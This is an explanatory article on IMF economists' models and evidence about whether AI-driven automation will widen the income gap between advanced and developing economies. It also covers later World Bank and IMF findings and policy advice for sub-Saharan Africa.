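# Cristian Alonso and co-authors on policy responses to AI-driven divergence between rich and poor countries

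## Why could AI make cheap labor less of an advantage?

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg, Siddharth Kothari, Chris Papageorgiou and Sidra Rehman argue that if machines replace workers easily, the gap in income per person between advanced and developing economies would widen, which they call divergence. Firms gain most from labor-replacing machines where labor is expensive, so better machines raise output most in countries that are already rich, and low wages become a weaker reason to produce in poor ones. In the simplest version of their model, both groups of countries end up richer, but advanced economies gain much more.

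In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, published in May 2018, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) modeled automation in a single economy. They concluded that it raises both growth and inequality, and that real wages fall at first and could take generations to recover. Later that year, ten IMF economists, including Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, added a second, poorer region to the model in *The Future of Work in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Abdychev, Alonso and colleagues, 2018). The five-author working paper followed in September 2020. Alonso, Kothari and Rehman (2020) summarized it for general readers on the IMF's blog on December 2, in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022) published the same conclusions in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* as *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* The 2018 studies and the 2020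 working paper carry notices that their views are not necessarily those of the IMF.

Much of the authors' concern is about timing. They expect Africa to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labor force by 2030, and policymakers had hoped these young workers would take jobs China was leaving behind as it grew richer. In the blog post, the three authors warn that "robots may steal these jobs".

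### The model

Alonso and co-authors use "robots" to cover AI software, machine learning, big data and networks as well as industrial machines. They treat all of these as a kind of capital that does the work of people, separate from traditional capital such as buildings and vehicles, which workers and robots both need.

The model has two regions, one advanced and one developing. A single household in each region owns everything there, supplies the labor, and divides its income between spending and saving. Households can lend their savings to the other region, but workers cannot move between regions. Wages adjust freely, so when firms want fewer workers, pay falls but nobody becomes unemployed.

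Firms in both regions use the same production function, the formula that turns inputs into output:

Y = A · K^α · [ e^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) · (bZ)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^((1−α)σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is traditional capital, L is labor and Z is the number of robots. The productivity of each robot is b, the share of income that goes to traditional capital is α (35 percent), and the weight of human labor relative to robots is e. Firms combine workers and robots into a pool of work, which they then combine with traditional capital. Robots compete with people inside the pool. But a bigger pool also makes traditional capital, such as warehouses and trucks, more useful, so a boom in robots sets off a boom in ordinary investment. Berg and colleagues had found that earlier models of automation lacked this link, which matters a good deal for poor countries.

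The argument depends mostly on two other symbols, A and σ. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or how much a country produces from given amounts of labor, capital and robots. It stands in for institutions, infrastructure and many other things that the model leaves out. σ is the elasticity of substitution between workers and robots, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other when relative costs change. Economists call the two substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. In examples from Abdychev and colleagues, a self-checkout machine that takes over from cashiers is a substitute, and a phone app that helps a farmer treat a pest infestation is a complement.

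In the basic model, the two regions differ only in TFP, not in their access to technology or the education of their workforces. Alonso and colleagues set the TFP gap so that income per person in the advanced region is 15 times that of the developing region, matching the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. This requires a TFP of about 0.19 in the developing region, against 1 in the advanced region. A roughly fivefold productivity gap produces a fifteenfold income gap because less productive places also accumulate less capital. Alonso and colleagues also assume that robots initially earn 4 percent of income in the advanced region, and they run the model for values of σ from 1 to 3, a range based only on suggestive evidence.

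They then double b, the productivity of robots, in both regions and compare the old steady state with the new one. A steady state is the long-run position an economy settles into after a change has taken full effect. Both regions get the better robots at the same time, so late adoption plays no part in the result. It does play a part in a later IMF staff model, from *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* by Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026).

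### High wages attract robots

The main mechanism, which the authors call the share-in-production channel, follows from how firms choose between workers and robots. A firm keeps adding both until the last dollar it spends on either brings in the same extra output. With the production function above, that condition becomes

Z/L = [(1−e)/e] · b^(σ−1) · (w/r)^σ

where w is the wage and r the cost of using a robot for a year. The authors assume the same e and b everywhere, and r is also equal in both regions, because savings move to wherever they earn more until returns match. Dividing the advanced region's equation by the developing region's therefore cancels everything except wages:

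(robots per worker, advanced) ÷ (robots per worker, developing) = (wage, advanced ÷ wage, developing)^σ

The table shows what the rule implies for different values of σ if wages in the advanced region are 10 times higher. Its last column compares how much firms spend on robots per dollar of wages.

| σ | Robots per worker, advanced relative to developing | Robot spending per dollar of wages, advanced relative to developing |
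|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times |
| 1 | 10 times | equal |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 100 times |

At σ = 1, the advanced region has 10 times as many robots per worker, but each worker also costs 10 times as much, so robots make up the same share of costs in both regions. At σ = 3, they make up a larger share in the advanced region. At the paper's starting point, firms there spend about 6.6 cents on robots for every dollar of wages (4 percent of income against 61 percent). Where wages are a tenth as high, firms would spend less than a tenth of a cent per dollar of wages.

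Abdychev and colleagues report the same effect in their own version of the model. Robots per worker are 15 times higher in the advanced region when robots are complements and almost 200 times higher when they are substitutes. The larger number fits their σ of 2. The smaller one seems to correspond to σ = 1, since the rule would give about 9 at the 0.8 they list for complements.

This initial difference decides who gains when robots improve, because the gain depends on how much robots already contribute to production. In the long run, saving brings the return on robots back to its old level, about 4 percent a year after depreciation, so doubling b halves the cost of a given amount of robot work. When σ = 3, firms respond so strongly that the robots' share of income rises by a factor of 2^(σ−1), or 4, which takes it from 4 to 16 percent in the advanced region. Traditional capital keeps its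 35 percent, and the workers' share drops from 61 to 49 percent. According to the equations, wages still rise by about 12 percent. For that to happen while the workers' share shrinks, output must grow by 39 percent, which is the long-run gain in income per person that Alonso and colleagues report for the advanced region.

The robot share also quadruples in the developing region, but it starts near zero and so stays very small. Firms there have few expensive workers to replace. The region's output rises in the long run, but by far less than the advanced region's, so it falls further behind. Its workers keep a larger share of income than workers in the advanced region, but that income is much smaller.

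### When the result reverses

All of this depends on σ. When σ = 1, the standard textbook case known as the Cobb-Douglas function, robots earn the same share of income in both regions. Doubling their productivity then raises output by the same percentage in each, and the income ratio stays at 15. Alonso and colleagues stress that none of their divergence results hold in this case.

When the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is below 1, the poorer region gains more. Robots then complement workers, and labor is cheapest in the developing region, so extra robots bring the highest return there. The first row of the table shows the reversal: robots make up a larger part of costs relative to wages where wages are low. Abdychev and colleagues find that better robots then bring convergence, and income per person rises more in sub-Saharan Africa than in the advanced region. Wages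 rise by more than the stock of robots, and labor's share of income increases in both regions, most of all in Africa.

The 2020 paper does not run the complements case, since its σ starts at 1. Someone who reads only the later texts could miss that the model's prediction of divergence depends on robots replacing workers. The 2018 paper, which used nearly the same equations, gave the hopeful case equal space. In this framework, cheap labor loses value when a machine can do the same job and gains value when the machine needs somebody to operate it.

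### Savings leave the developing region

The long-run comparison leaves out a difficult transition. When robots become more productive, firms want more of them and more of the traditional capital used with them, especially in the advanced region. Households in the developing region help finance this investment by lending abroad, where returns have jumped. They can do so because the model has open capital accounts, meaning rules that let savings and investment move freely across borders. Alonso and colleagues describe capital as flowing "uphill", from the poor region to the rich one.

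In the simulation, robot productivity doubles over four periods and then stays constant. At σ = 3, the stock of robots grows in both regions, but the developing region's stock of traditional capital shrinks for a long time and its GDP falls. Wages fall in both regions as firms shift from workers to robots. They fall further and for longer in the developing region because its remaining workers also have less capital to work with. Consumption falls in both regions in the first few years, and this fall is also larger and longer in the developing region.

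Abdychev and colleagues roughly estimate the effect for the milder case of σ = 2. Over 20 years, with no other source of productivity growth, a doubling of robot productivity leaves income per person slightly lower in sub-Saharan Africa but adds about 0.5 percent a year in the advanced region. They advise caution with such numbers because nobody can measure in advance how much robots will improve.

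The lending gives the developing region claims on the advanced region's robots, and in the final steady state the interest from abroad lets it consume more than it produces. In a variant without these flows, the region escapes most of the slump but loses this income. Because of this income, Alonso and co-authors regard better robots as a welfare gain for both regions, even as the gap in GDP widens. But the model gives each region one household that both works and owns the foreign assets, so the household whose wage falls also collects the interest. In an actual low-income country, those would mostly be different people. Alonso and co-authors note that labor's share of national income, which includes earnings from abroad, falls substantially in the developing region, and they take this as a sign that inequality could rise there too.

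### Falling export prices

The remaining channel can leave the developing region permanently poorer. Alonso and colleagues show this by making the model more realistic in two steps.

Alonso and co-authors first split workers into skilled and unskilled, and assume that robots replace the unskilled and complement the skilled. Skilled workers, those with more than a secondary education, make up 30 percent of the workforce in the advanced region and 2 percent in the developing region. Differences in education now explain part of the income gap, so the developing region needs a TFP of about 0.38 to match the data, twice the earlier figure. Divergence becomes milder. At σ = 3, the advanced region gains about 23 percent instead of 39, because robots can replace only some of its workers and the supply of skilled workers is fixed. As firms buy more robots, skilled wages rise and the return on further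 investment falls. Unskilled wages can fall in absolute terms, and they fall more in the advanced region, where firms install more robots.

The second step adds trade in two goods, one of which relies more on skilled workers. Skilled workers receive 35 percent of the income from the skill-intensive good and 25 percent from the labor-intensive good. Because the developing region has so few skilled workers, it makes only the labor-intensive good and imports the other.

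Better robots now reduce the demand for unskilled workers everywhere, and unskilled wages fall. The labor-intensive good becomes cheaper to make, so its price drops relative to that of the skill-intensive good. This worsens the developing region's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, and makes investment in the industry less attractive. In the advanced region, the benefit of better robots outweighs the lower price, and firms produce more of the labor-intensive good than before. Alonso and co-authors compare this to "re-shoring", the return of factories from low-wage countries. In the developing region, the benefit is too small to make up for the lower price, so output of the labor-intensive good shrinks. The region's GDP shrinks too, because it makes nothing else. For large values of σ, the loss is permanent.

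The price channel needs more assumptions than the argument about wages does. It requires two kinds of labor, specialization by skill, and robots that replace unskilled workers in particular. Alonso and co-authors also concede that the model leaves out forces that could help or hurt poor countries. New technology may let these countries skip stages of development, as mobile phones made landline networks unnecessary. The model also treats no good as special for growth and assumes that factory workers and managers learn nothing they can use later, so a country that loses an industry to re-shoring loses only the income from it. East Asian countries grew rich by learning to make simple goods and then moving on to harder ones. If that kind of learning matters, the model understates what developing countries stand to lose.

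The assumption about which workers robots replace is the most fragile of these, and Alonso and co-authors address the alternative in a footnote. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, labor-intensive goods would become more expensive relative to skill-intensive ones, and the countries that export labor-intensive goods would gain.

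## Does the evidence show cheap labor losing its value?

The model depends on high wages attracting machines. Alonso and colleagues checked this against counts of industrial robots, the programmable arms that factories use to weld, lift and assemble. They had no comparable count for AI software, so their evidence covers only a small part of what counts as a robot in the model.

### Robots and wages

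Among 43 countries in 2010, those with 1 percent higher wages had, on average, about 1.65 percent more robots per manufacturing worker. This result hardly changed when Alonso and co-authors converted wages into dollars in different ways or left out countries that export commodities.

They also compared changes over time. The slope was about 3, but only after they dropped Iran, Argentina and Greece, where real wages had fallen sharply, probably because of sanctions or economic crises. With all countries included, it was barely above 1. There is a reasonable case for dropping the three, since a factory does not scrap its robots when a crisis cuts pay. But because the slope depends so much on three countries, the result is weak evidence for any particular number.

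The size of each slope matters because, under the model's rule for robots per worker, it is a rough estimate of σ. The table shows what each slope would mean, using 1.1 for "barely above 1". The last column is calculated from the basic model, assuming that robot productivity doubles, as in the paper, and starting from a 15-fold income gap.

| Slope, read as σ | Robots per worker where wages are 10 times higher | Income gap after robots improve |
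|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13 times | 15.2 times |
| 1.65 | 45 times | about 16 times |
| 3 | 1,000 times | about 21 times |

So the data are compatible with anything from almost no divergence to a great deal of it. Alonso and co-authors suggest that σ lies between 1.5 and 3, but say that a rigorous estimate was beyond the scope of their paper.

The slope equals σ only if robots cost the same everywhere. They may cost less in richer countries, which have cheaper credit and more technicians. If the yearly cost of a robot falls by 0.2 percent for every 1 percent rise in wages, a true σ of about 1.4 would produce the slope of 1.65. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since robots can raise wages by making workers more productive.

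Two estimates from the United States are higher. Alonso and co-authors cite work by Eden and Gaggl, who found that the elasticity between workers and information technology rose from 2.5 in the late 1990s to 3.3. Berg, Buffie and Zanna put it at 2.1 for unskilled workers. Computers and software are closer to AI than welding arms are, but the Eden and Gaggl data end in 2013, well before generative AI, which produces text, code and images. Overall, σ seems likely to be above 1 for the older technologies, but the evidence is much weaker for a value near 3, which produces the paper's most dramatic results.

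Low wages have not kept robots out of developing countries altogether. Middle-income countries had about 5 percent of the world's industrial robots in 2010 and almost 24 percent by 2016, largely because of China. Advanced economies still had many more robots per worker.

### Exports that machines could take over

A poor country can lose work to robots abroad if the countries that buy its exports start using robots to make those goods themselves. To see which exports were at risk, Abdychev and colleagues took two published ratings of how easily machines could do the work of each occupation and converted them into ratings for industries, then for export goods.

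The two resulting indices contradict each other. With Frey and Osborne's ratings, which focus on routine work, the exports of poorer countries looked more exposed than those of rich ones. Crops, processed food, paper and wood products scored high, and these make up most of what sub-Saharan Africa exports apart from commodities. With ratings by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, which focus on machine learning and nonroutine mental work, the exports of rich countries looked more exposed, especially sophisticated electronics and machinery.

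Both indices rate clothing and textiles as vulnerable and mining as less so. The clothing rating is bad news for countries that hope to industrialize with cheap labor, because sewing garments is one of the usual ways to start. But the indices measure only what machines could do, so they don't show that any factory has moved.

As of 2026, the effect on factories was still mostly a forecast. According to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, low labor costs "could become less important" as robots learn more complex tasks. Meanwhile, AI has created factory work in some developing countries. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, goods used to build AI systems, such as chips and data center equipment, grew from about 13 to nearly 17 percent of world trade. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of these exports by value, led by China,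 Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, which already had electronics industries. African countries with few factories gain little from this demand.

### Offshored office work

The recent evidence on services is more direct. Call centers, data processing and other outsourced office work employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, and AI can already do parts of these jobs. The World Bank cites a 2026 study by Betai and Chen, which found that jobs outsourced to developing countries on a large online freelance platform fell by 39 percent in 2025. The decline was especially large in occupations that AI can easily replace.

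That is a large drop, but the wider decline may be smaller than the one on freelance platforms. A client can stop hiring freelancers immediately, whereas a bank with a call center in Manila has contracts, trained staff and customers who prefer to talk to a person. The World Bank also cites Bastos and Nayyar, who found no measurable effect of AI on US trade in services, and Stapleton and O'Kane, who found in 2021, before ChatGPT, that AI could increase offshoring by making workers abroad more productive.

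Job advertisements in South Asia suggest a modest decline in hiring. The World Bank compared postings by about 196,000 firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Postings by firms with high exposure to AI fell by 1.6 percent relative to those by firms with low exposure. The decline was larger among firms with foreign owners or customers than among purely local ones. This could be because multinationals are moving automated tasks back home or because local firms are slower to adopt AI. Monthly listings fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace.

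A comparison of 84 economies from 2021 to 2025 fits the model better. After ChatGPT appeared, postings for jobs that AI can replace fell strongly in high-income countries, while the decline elsewhere was small and not statistically significant. This pattern would be expected if firms automate expensive workers first. The World Bank attributes the difference to slower AI adoption in poorer countries. The data cannot separate the two explanations, because low wages also give firms a reason to adopt AI slowly.

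Even small losses matter in countries with few good jobs. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up service exports, and youth unemployment exceeds 25 percent in some countries in their region.

AI can also increase trade by lowering the cost of doing business across borders. When eBay introduced machine translation, international trade on the site rose by 17.5 percent, according to a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The World Trade Organization projects that AI will raise global trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040. Better translation could help a Kenyan accountant find clients abroad, but AI may also do some of the accounting.

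Cheap labor seems to be losing value in some offshored services. But the people affected are mostly educated office workers, while the 2020 paper was about the risk of robots replacing unskilled workers.

### What if AI replaces skilled workers?

Three years later, two of the paper's authors took up this problem in *Technology's Bifurcated Bite* (Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri, 2023), which discusses experiments where generative AI made people more productive at writing, legal analysis and programming. The least-skilled participants gained most. The three economists contrasted this with the earlier emphasis on robots replacing unskilled labor, and they called the effect on different countries "uncertain". Generative AI could strengthen the workforce in poor countries by serving as a tutor and programming assistant, but it could also widen the gap if those countries lack data, expertise and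 access to the technology.

A later experiment in Kenya, described by the World Bank, shows that weaker performers do not always gain from AI. Researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser. Businesses already doing well improved, but struggling ones did worse. The struggling owners tended to follow generic advice that did not suit them, while the stronger owners asked for more specific suggestions and used them better.

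Generative AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries because most people there do manual work. The World Bank (2026) estimates that it could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. The share of jobs it could make more productive is nearly the same, at 16.2 and 18.7 percent respectively.

However, the estimates assume that people keep doing the same tasks and that AI mainly affects office work. The World Bank also modeled a scenario in which AI spreads to routine manual work. More than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries would then be exposed to AI by 2035, about twice as much as under moderate progress. Factory and farm workers would face the kind of machine that the 2020 paper describes.

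If machines replace skilled workers instead, the model's terms-of-trade effect reverses and benefits the developing region. The paper's numbers also imply that the income gap would not widen through differences in machine use. In the version with one good and two skill levels, skilled workers receive 30 percent of income in both regions. They are 15 times scarcer in the developing region, but that region is also 15 times poorer, so they earn the same wage in both. Firms in both regions would therefore use the same number of machines per skilled worker, and better machines would raise output by the same percentage.

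In practice, though, a programmer in Nairobi usually earns much less than one in New York, which is why companies offshore such work. Firms in rich countries therefore still have the stronger reason to automate that work. The benefit from better terms of trade would also vary among developing countries, a difference hidden by grouping them into a single "developing region". Bangladesh mainly exports clothes, so it could gain as office services became cheaper. The Philippines and India export those services, and AI would push down the price they receive.

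### Who is gaining so far?

AI can improve a job only if somebody uses it to do that job. In April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income, 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. According to the World Bank, the rate in high-income countries was 36 times the rate in low-income countries, although the share of jobs suited to AI was only three times as high.

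The gap is smaller among established businesses. In a 2026 survey of formal firms with at least five workers, about 20 percent of those in six developing countries had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported rates similar to American ones. More advanced uses, such as AI agents and automated workflows, were less than half as common in the developing countries as in the United States. But the survey leaves out much of the workforce, because nearly 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than 10 people, and more than half work for themselves.

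The World Bank expects that, at current rates of adoption, AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of that gap to lower adoption in developing economies and the rest to their having fewer jobs that suit AI.

The most detailed estimate of gains from actual AI use comes from Fan and Nguyen (2026) in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper published in July. They used samples of conversations with the chatbot Claude that its US developer, Anthropic, had sorted by work task and country. They multiplied the hours saved on each task by local wages, then scaled up the result to cover other chatbots.

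They valued the time saved in February 2026 at $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, with 96 percent of it in high-income countries. The savings were worth 4.2 percent of GDP there, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income countries. The share is smaller in poorer countries because people there use AI less for work. Lower wages explain part of the gap in dollars, but they can explain little of the gap relative to GDP, because GDP is lower in those countries too.

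The figures are rough. They cover conversations on Claude's website but exclude its use inside business software and all use in China, where Anthropic does not operate. Claude itself estimated how many hours each task saved. The total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, depending on how Fan and Nguyen scale up from Claude to all chatbots. They apply the same scaling to every country, so they would understate the gains of poorer countries if people there prefer other chatbots.

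Time saved is also different from income gained. The study does not cover job losses or show whether workers or their employers benefit. If an American company uses a chatbot for work that it used to send to Manila, the time saved counts as an American gain, but the lost contract does not appear.

Within developing countries, the gains go mostly to a small group of professionals. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is zero when each occupation's share of the time saved matches its share of employment, and close to 1 when nearly all the time saved goes to the best-paid occupations. The index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5 percent of workers. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it fell in 53 of 110 countries, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It did not change in about a third of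 countries, because all the AI use that Anthropic could classify there belonged to a single occupational group.

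## What do they advise developing countries to do?

Alonso and colleagues spend about a page on policy. They write that there is "no silver bullet" against divergence, but that raising productivity and workers' skills has become more urgent for developing countries. Their detailed recommendations come from the 2018 report on work in sub-Saharan Africa, which three of the five co-wrote.

### Productivity and skills

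Alonso and colleagues argue that raising total factor productivity (TFP), which is always useful, is even more valuable during an AI revolution. In their model, a country that raises TFP, for example through better roads, courts and power supply, gets more out of the workers and machines it already has. Wages then rise, which gives firms a reason to buy robots, and traditional capital earns more, so firms invest in both. This extra investment produces more when robots improve.

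In the model's equations, better robots do increase the income gain from raising TFP, but only slightly for the poorest countries, because they start with so few robots. In the basic model with σ = 3, doubling the developing region's TFP would multiply its long-run income per person by about 2.92 with the old robots and 2.95 with the better ones. The difference becomes large only if the region closes the whole TFP gap, which would raise its income about 15-fold with the old robots and 21-fold with the better ones. So the case for raising TFP in a low-income country is mostly the same as it was before AI.

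The argument for skills comes from the version of the model with two kinds of workers, in which robots replace unskilled workers and complement skilled ones. More robots make each skilled worker more productive, and more skilled workers raise the return on robots. Education moves people from the group that competes with robots to the group that works with them. If machines also replace skilled workers, as generative AI sometimes does, education no longer protects people from replacement, although it may still make them more productive.

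Alonso and colleagues infer this advice from how the model works and do not simulate either policy. In their simulations, robots become twice as productive while each region's TFP and skills stay the same. The advanced region gains less in the version with two kinds of workers (about 23 percent instead of 39), but this does not test education policy, because the result is for the advanced region and that version also starts from a smaller TFP gap.

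A rough calculation with the same equations suggests that using education to double the skilled share of the developing region's workforce, from 2 to 4 percent, would raise its long-run output by about 36 percent. That is probably too optimistic, because skilled workers in the model receive 30 percent of income however few they are. Each one therefore initially earns about 42 times as much as an unskilled worker.

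Alonso and colleagues' most urgent warning is that Africa's demographic dividend could turn negative without a rapid shift toward productivity and education. A demographic dividend is the growth a country can gain when its working-age population rises relative to the number of children and older people. In other regions, this population change raised savings and investment.

Abdychev and colleagues expected sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population to grow by 20 million a year for two decades. The region had added only about 9 million jobs a year since 2000, and about 6 million of those were self-employment or unpaid work in a family business. The 2020 model has a constant population and no unemployment, so the warning is a judgment about these trends rather than a result of the model.

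### The 2018 recommendations

Abdychev and colleagues recommend investing in infrastructure, making education flexible, improving urban planning, increasing trade within Africa and widening social safety nets. They also mention diversifying exports, though not as one of their five main recommendations.

Infrastructure costs the most. Alonso and co-authors cite an African Development Bank estimate that the region needs to spend $130 billion to $170 billion a year for 20 years. Only $4 billion to $7 billion of this is for digital networks, and the rest is for transport, electricity, water and sanitation. They conclude that digital infrastructure may be fairly affordable. But phone masts and data centers need electricity, so governments have to invest in power too. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF staff paper on AI in sub-Saharan Africa, that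 78 percent of firms there have regular power cuts. These cost firms an average of 8.4 percent of their annual sales.

Abdychev and colleagues argue in their policy chapter that governments can influence whether machines replace or help people by teaching skills that complement the machines. This goes beyond their model, which treats σ, a measure of how easily robots replace workers, as a fixed feature of technology. They recommend full enrollment, digital literacy and technology in every classroom, and expect secondary education to matter more. They call for "flexible" education systems because nobody knows which skills employers will need.

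Some evidence now supports using AI in classrooms. Schindler and colleagues cite a six-week program in Nigerian secondary schools in which tutoring with a chatbot produced gains equivalent to roughly two years of schooling. Six weeks is too short to show whether pupils remember what they learned. Two years of schooling is also a smaller gain if pupils usually learn little in a year.

Urban planning matters because badly run cities raise the wages that formal employers have to pay. According to Abdychev and colleagues, African cities are congested and poorly connected, and food and transport cost a lot relative to incomes. They recommend clearer property rights, formal land markets and better public services. If commuting became cheaper, firms could pay lower wages without making their workers poorer.

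More trade within Africa would give firms other customers if rich countries moved production home or raised tariffs. Alonso and his co-authors want governments to carry out the Continental Free Trade Agreement and build infrastructure that connects neighboring countries. A larger shared market could also attract foreign investors.

In the worst of their three scenarios for 2040, robots bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and African governments are left in debt for infrastructure meant to attract export factories. The scenarios are stories developed in a workshop, not forecasts, but they are a reason to prefer projects that would be useful even if the factories never came. For example, a town needs electricity with or without a garment factory, while a port built for that factory may have no other use.

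The main recommendation for people who lose income is safety nets. Many Africans already depend on irregular informal work and have only family and friends to support them. Digital identification and mobile payments could help governments reach them, but Abdychev and colleagues note that governments would need to collect more taxes to pay for the benefits.

Diversification makes sense as a hedge because the authors' two indices give different rankings of which exports are most vulnerable to automation. But a mineral exporter that followed the usual development advice and moved into garments could become more exposed, since clothing scores as more vulnerable than mining on both indices. The authors do not say which industries to choose.

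### How much productivity growth would be enough?

Unlike the 2020 paper, the 2018 report includes a simulation of faster TFP growth. Abdychev and colleagues assume that robots replace workers fairly easily (σ = 2) and that robot productivity doubles, then compare three rates of TFP growth over about two decades.

| Annual TFP growth in sub-Saharan Africa | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The region falls further behind |
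| 0.9 percent, the average for 2000–2014 | The region still does not catch up |
| 3 percent | The gap with advanced economies falls from 15 to 1 to about 7 to 1 |

Alonso and co-authors describe the last result as halving the productivity gap, but their figure of 15 is a ratio of income per person, not productivity. If that ratio were 7 to 1, sub-Saharan Africa would be slightly richer relative to the United States than India was in 2018.

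The 3 percent figure depends on optimistic assumptions. Alonso and co-authors start with a published estimate that opening up to trade can add 0.25 percentage points to annual TFP growth, then double it because Africa trades so little. By another estimate, moving labor and capital to more efficient uses could add 1.5 to 2 points. Together with the historic 0.9 percent, this comes to about 3 percent. The simulation needs rapid growth for 20 years, but the second estimate covers only the medium term, and the boost should fade once the most wasteful uses of labor and capital are gone.

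Africa's record since then makes the target look even harder to reach. According to the news site Finance in Africa, the IMF found in its April 2026 regional outlook that TFP had added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth over the previous 25 years. The 0.9 percent average came from a period that included a commodity boom. Reaching 3 percent would mean improving productivity about 12 times as fast as the region did over those 25 years.

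### India's digital infrastructure

*Stacking up the Benefits* (Alonso, Bhojwani and colleagues, 2023) describes India Stack, a detailed example of digital investment. This set of shared digital systems for identification, payments and data lets both government agencies and private companies build services on it. The identification system, Aadhaar, gives each person a number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face.

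The government uses these systems to pay benefits directly. A welfare program sends its list of recipients to the government's payment system, which confirms their bank accounts and transfers the money. This bypasses middlemen and makes it harder to claim benefits under invented names. Waste had been a serious problem. In 2012, an estimated 36 percent of spending on the main subsidized food program never reached the intended households. The payment system does not check whether people are poor enough to qualify, so each program still has to do that.

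India's government estimates that digital infrastructure and other governance reforms had saved 1.1 percent of GDP by March 2021, but the estimate does not separate the digital systems from the other reforms. Early in the pandemic, about 87 percent of poor households received some form of government support. Digital identification also cut banks' cost of checking a new customer from $12 to 6 cents.

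Other countries would find parts of this hard to copy. India had many skilled software engineers, and people need a smartphone and a bank account to use all of India Stack's features. But Alonso, Bhojwani and colleagues do not consider these conditions essential. Countries can share open-source software, and mobile money works on basic phones.

India's success also depended on other policies. A government campaign opened more than 460 million low-cost bank accounts, and a mobile operator that entered the market in 2016 drove data prices down by 90 percent. Even so, only 14.9 percent of rural households had internet access, compared with 42 percent in cities. When the paper came out in March 2023, India still had no comprehensive data protection law.

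The most useful lesson for African governments may be that digital systems can make safety nets cheaper to run. The savings would pay for some of the other recommendations, but cutting waste in welfare spending is much easier than achieving 3 percent growth in total factor productivity across the whole economy.

### From displacement to slow adoption

By 2026, IMF staff had a different main concern about Africa, which was that other regions would adopt AI faster and pull further ahead. Schindler and colleagues, none of whom worked on the 2020 paper, argue that "the main risk is not disruption but irrelevance". They estimate that about four-fifths of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have little exposure to current AI, about 13 percent are at significant risk of replacement, and almost 10 percent are likely to benefit.

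To estimate the effect on productivity, they multiply three numbers for each sector: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of firms or workers that use it, and the savings on each task. They add up the results, weighted by each sector's size. Because they multiply the numbers, low adoption keeps the total small even if AI works very well.

Under current conditions, AI would raise the region's productivity by 0.2 percent over ten years, compared with about 1 percent in Europe. With the investment that would follow, GDP would rise by 0.4 percent. The 0.2 percent figure in the paper refers to productivity, although an IMF article republished by the news agency IPS (2026) gives it as the effect on GDP.

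Reforms could make the gain about ten times larger. The table shows where the increase would come from.

| Source of gain over ten years | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI becomes useful in more sectors | 0.3 |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 |
| Larger gains in agriculture | 0.8 |
| Total productivity gain | 2.1 |
| Additional investment | 1.9 |
| Total GDP gain | 4.0 |

The faster-adoption line assumes that about 40 percent of potential users adopt AI, compared with less than 10 percent now. The farming estimate is more speculative, but field studies give it some support. In one study, which lasted only one season, farmers who received AI-generated advice by text message had 16.6 percent higher yields and 23 percent higher farm income than a matched comparison group. If most farmers produced more, crop prices could fall, and farmers' incomes would then rise by less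 than their yields.

Even a gain of 4 percent over a decade adds less than half a percentage point to growth each year. The estimate could be too low, since it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries made with AI. But the high-adoption case assumes that governments fix several problems at once, including electricity, internet access and skills.

The two papers explain low adoption differently, which matters for policy. In the 2020 model, firms in poor countries sensibly buy few robots because wages are low. A government that subsidized labor-saving machines there would be paying firms to replace workers who cost less than the machines. Schindler and colleagues also mention cheap labor, but they focus on obstacles that stop people from using tools that would benefit them. For example, a farmer may want advice on pests but have no affordable way to get it. AI that gives such advice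 helps workers instead of replacing them, so low wages are no reason to avoid it. It also resembles the case in the 2018 report where better machines help poor countries catch up.

The newer estimates do not rule out the earlier danger, because they measure the direct benefits of using AI within Africa and hold wages and prices constant. They leave out any losses if robots elsewhere make African exports less valuable. For example, a country could adopt AI successfully on its farms and still lose garment orders to automated factories abroad.

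### General advice, large bills

One could object that much of this advice is too general. Total factor productivity covers so much that advice to raise it doesn't tell a government which policies to adopt. Better schools, electricity and roads would also be worth having without AI. Alonso and colleagues accept part of this criticism when they write that raising productivity and skills is "easier said than done".

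The 2018 recommendations are more specific, but they do not include a ranking or a full budget. The African Development Bank's infrastructure estimate alone comes to about $130 to $170 per person each year, based on the region's 2018 population. Education and safety nets would cost extra. Abdychev and colleagues acknowledge that governments have little room to borrow or spend, and call for help from private investors, philanthropists and the international community.

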